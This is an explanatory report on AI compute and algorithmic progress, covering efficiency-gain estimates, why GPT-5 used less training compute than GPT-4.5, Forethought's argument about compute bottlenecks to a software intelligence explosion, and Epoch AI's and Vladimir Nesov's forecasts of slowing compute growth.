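Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, through better model designs, data and training methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the operations, or train a better one with the same number of operations.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Epoch AI uses 3 times, with a range of 2 to 6, while another estimate is about 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50. Estimates are higher still, at 16 to 60 times a year, for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level falls after some developer has already reached it.

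| Estimate | Gain per year | Low value after three years | High value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 times (2 to 6) | 8 times | 216 times |
| Wider range | 6 times (1 to 50) | none | 125,000 times |
| Catch-up | 16 to 60 times | about 4,100 times | 216,000 times |

If algorithms improved 3 times a year, they would improve 27-fold in three years, slightly more than the 25-fold increase in hardware from Grok 4 to a run on the whole Shackelford site. A developer without the site could then match that gain by waiting three years for better algorithms. At 2 times a year, the three-year improvement would be 8-fold, about a third of the increase from hardware. If the true figure were 1, hardware would account for all the growth, and if it were 50, the size of the site would hardly matter. Those extremes are unlikely to hold for three years in a row, but even a range from 8-fold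 to 216-fold is too wide to tell whether hardware or software will contribute more by 2029.

Better algorithms shorten the time that the site's owner stays ahead of competitors, but they do not remove its advantage at any one time, because the owner benefits from them too. If reaching some new capability takes the whole of Shackelford, and catch-up progress is 16 times a year, another developer could reach it a year later with about 260,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two buildings at Abilene. At 60 times a year, 70,000 would be enough. The short lag of Chinese models behind American ones fits this pattern.

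Followers save computation because they can skip failed experiments. They read papers, hear rumors, study how the leading models behave and train on their outputs. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, so the spending data are weak evidence either way.

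### Why GPT-5 probably used less computation than GPT-4.5

A developer with more hardware does not always use it for a larger final training run. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI.

The cause was a change in post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training. Most developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while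 spending on post-training stays at $2 million. The saving varies by task, and Epoch AI offers the numbers only as a rough guide.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but post-training a larger model takes more experiments, time and specialised data, and OpenAI was in a hurry. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI therefore improved a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

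GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the very largest runs kept growing fivefold each year. Some of those runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce clearly better models.

Hardware still mattered to GPT-5. Although OpenAI spent less on the final training run, its projected spending on research compute, which went towards working out how to do that run, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the saving on the final run to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large part of the total, tripling it requires nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its largest run so far supports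 that prediction.

Astra's run may not have been much larger than Grok 4's, however. 100,000 of Abilene's chips would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on the assumptions used for Shackelford, one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI has not said how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips, so the real total could be several times larger. Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 and led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. If the estimate of Astra's compute is roughly right, most of the improvement over Grok 4 came from methods and data.

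### The compute that better algorithms need

Hardware may limit what models can do even when the gains come from better algorithms, because researchers need hardware to find those algorithms. They have to test ideas by training models, and some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. If progress in algorithms depends on the number of experiments, then a company's chips also determine that progress, with some delay, and a government that stopped new data centers would slow progress in algorithms as well as the growth of computing power.

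This argument matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Such systems could supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, each improving the next generation's algorithms, without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

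pace of progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is compute, L is the amount of research labor, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that C stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
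| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |

In an article that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

Forethought argues that ρ is probably closer to zero in AI research. Economists measured ρ in industries where the ratio of workers to machines changed by perhaps a factor of two, while automated research would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more of them each year. Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible,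 because AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. It concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0.

One of its arguments is that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from small experiments, but weaker evidence that they can do without more compute, because total compute grew enormously over the same decade and nobody has observed what happens when it stops growing.

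Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, even with these bottlenecks. It defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If that happened, the chips already installed would be enough for systems far more capable than those of 2026, and decisions about how to use existing sites would matter much more than decisions about new ones.

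Other researchers doubt both the evidence and the conclusion. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill find the data on both sides shakier than most people realize and call for experiments to settle the question. In a July 2026 report also listed there, Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, and that difficulty in doing so could limit progress even if they had enough chips. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030 if AI speeds up AI research, but they also consider a plateau plausible.

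### Epoch AI's forecast of slower growth

If compute does limit progress, then progress after the sites now under construction open will depend partly on how fast companies can add more. In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that compute growth would slow. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, as developers move from renting chips to building data centers and then to needing new chip factories. With this delay, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035.

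Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little under two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would account for less than half of the five-year delay. The rest accumulates because investors wait to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next one, and each wait is longer than the last. On this forecast, the stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average over the decade.

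The forecast covers a developer's total compute. According to the paper, training runs could keep growing fivefold each year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that compute. The paper also acknowledges that the effect on lead times might be only half as large as it estimates, and that developers could save time by applying for permits before they have funding. Better measures of AI's economic value might also let investors decide without waiting for a product.

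A year later, most measures showed no slowdown:

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2 times (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | about 3 times (2025 to 2026) |
| Computing power of the largest sites | 2.5 times (2019 to 2025) | 3.3 times (August 2024 to June 2026) |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | about 6 times (2023) | about 2.5 times (since 2024) |

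OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, at 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Higher prices explain some of this, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. But outside forecasters expected OpenAI's power capacity to grow from 1.9 GW to between 5 and 6 GW during the year, so most of the increase went to more compute, not higher prices.

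The figures for the largest sites use two somewhat different measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI found that the record for a single data center has since doubled every seven months. Only worldwide additions have slowed, after the 2023 surge but before the forecast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

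The forecast was therefore too early if it meant 2026, but that year was a weak test because companies had already decided on most of its new capacity when Epoch AI published the forecast. Projects several times larger also have long lead times. OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, should not be complete until 2032. However, Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, the fast end of its earlier estimate.

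Epoch AI's list of planned sites gives an early hint of slower growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the computing capacity of the largest site to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. But the list could easily miss a site that a company builds quickly in an existing factory, as xAI did in Memphis.

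A different limit may take effect before lead times do. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have grown partly by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

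### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, also starts with spending. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he compares the roughly 24,000 chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the full Abilene campus of 2026. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Each year, chips provided about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, and most of the remaining growth came from developers spending more.

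Spending cannot keep growing at that pace. Nesov calculates that a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve:

3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2028 ≈ 2,000 times in six years

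1.4 times a year from 2028 ≈ 2,000 times in about 22 years

On these figures, the growth that developers achieved in six years would take them until about 2050 to repeat.

The sites now under construction suggest the pace may drop even before 2028. Nesov's system for that year has the computing power of about 15 million H100s, 3.6 times as much as Epoch AI expects at Shackelford. All seven Stargate sites together would barely exceed it. A developer could reach his figure only by training across many sites, which is harder than training at one.

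Several readers accepted a slowdown but questioned its size. One pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if spending stopped growing, cutting the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would bring the date forward by only 2.8 years. Another reader estimated growth from physical supply instead, with chip production growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, which would put the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045. The assumption about spending matters more than either correction, because the slowdown starts later if AI earns enough to pay for a $770 billion system.

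Nesov adds that developers are running out of text. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. This saves computation, but the best results require up to six times as much text for each active part of the model. He estimates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of the computation, so a run on the whole Shackelford site would need about 700 trillion. Alibaba and Meta have reported using 36 trillion to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which gives at most 200 trillion. They could also use video, synthetic data or more reinforcement learning, but with pre-training alone, a company with 4.2 million H100-equivalents might not be able to improve its model in proportion to its hardware.

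Nesov was also unsure in 2025 whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities or mostly drew out what they had already learned in pre-training. In one experiment he cites, a model trained this way did better than the original when each had a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had hundreds. If that held generally, pre-training would set a ceiling on what later training could achieve. Results from 2026 make a low ceiling less likely, though they don't rule out a higher one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, and Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability in September.

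Even if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, models will probably keep improving at their earlier pace for a while. One reader of Nesov's essay expected a clear slowdown only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger training runs. The same reader guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, progress in algorithms would take two or three years to fall to half its speed.
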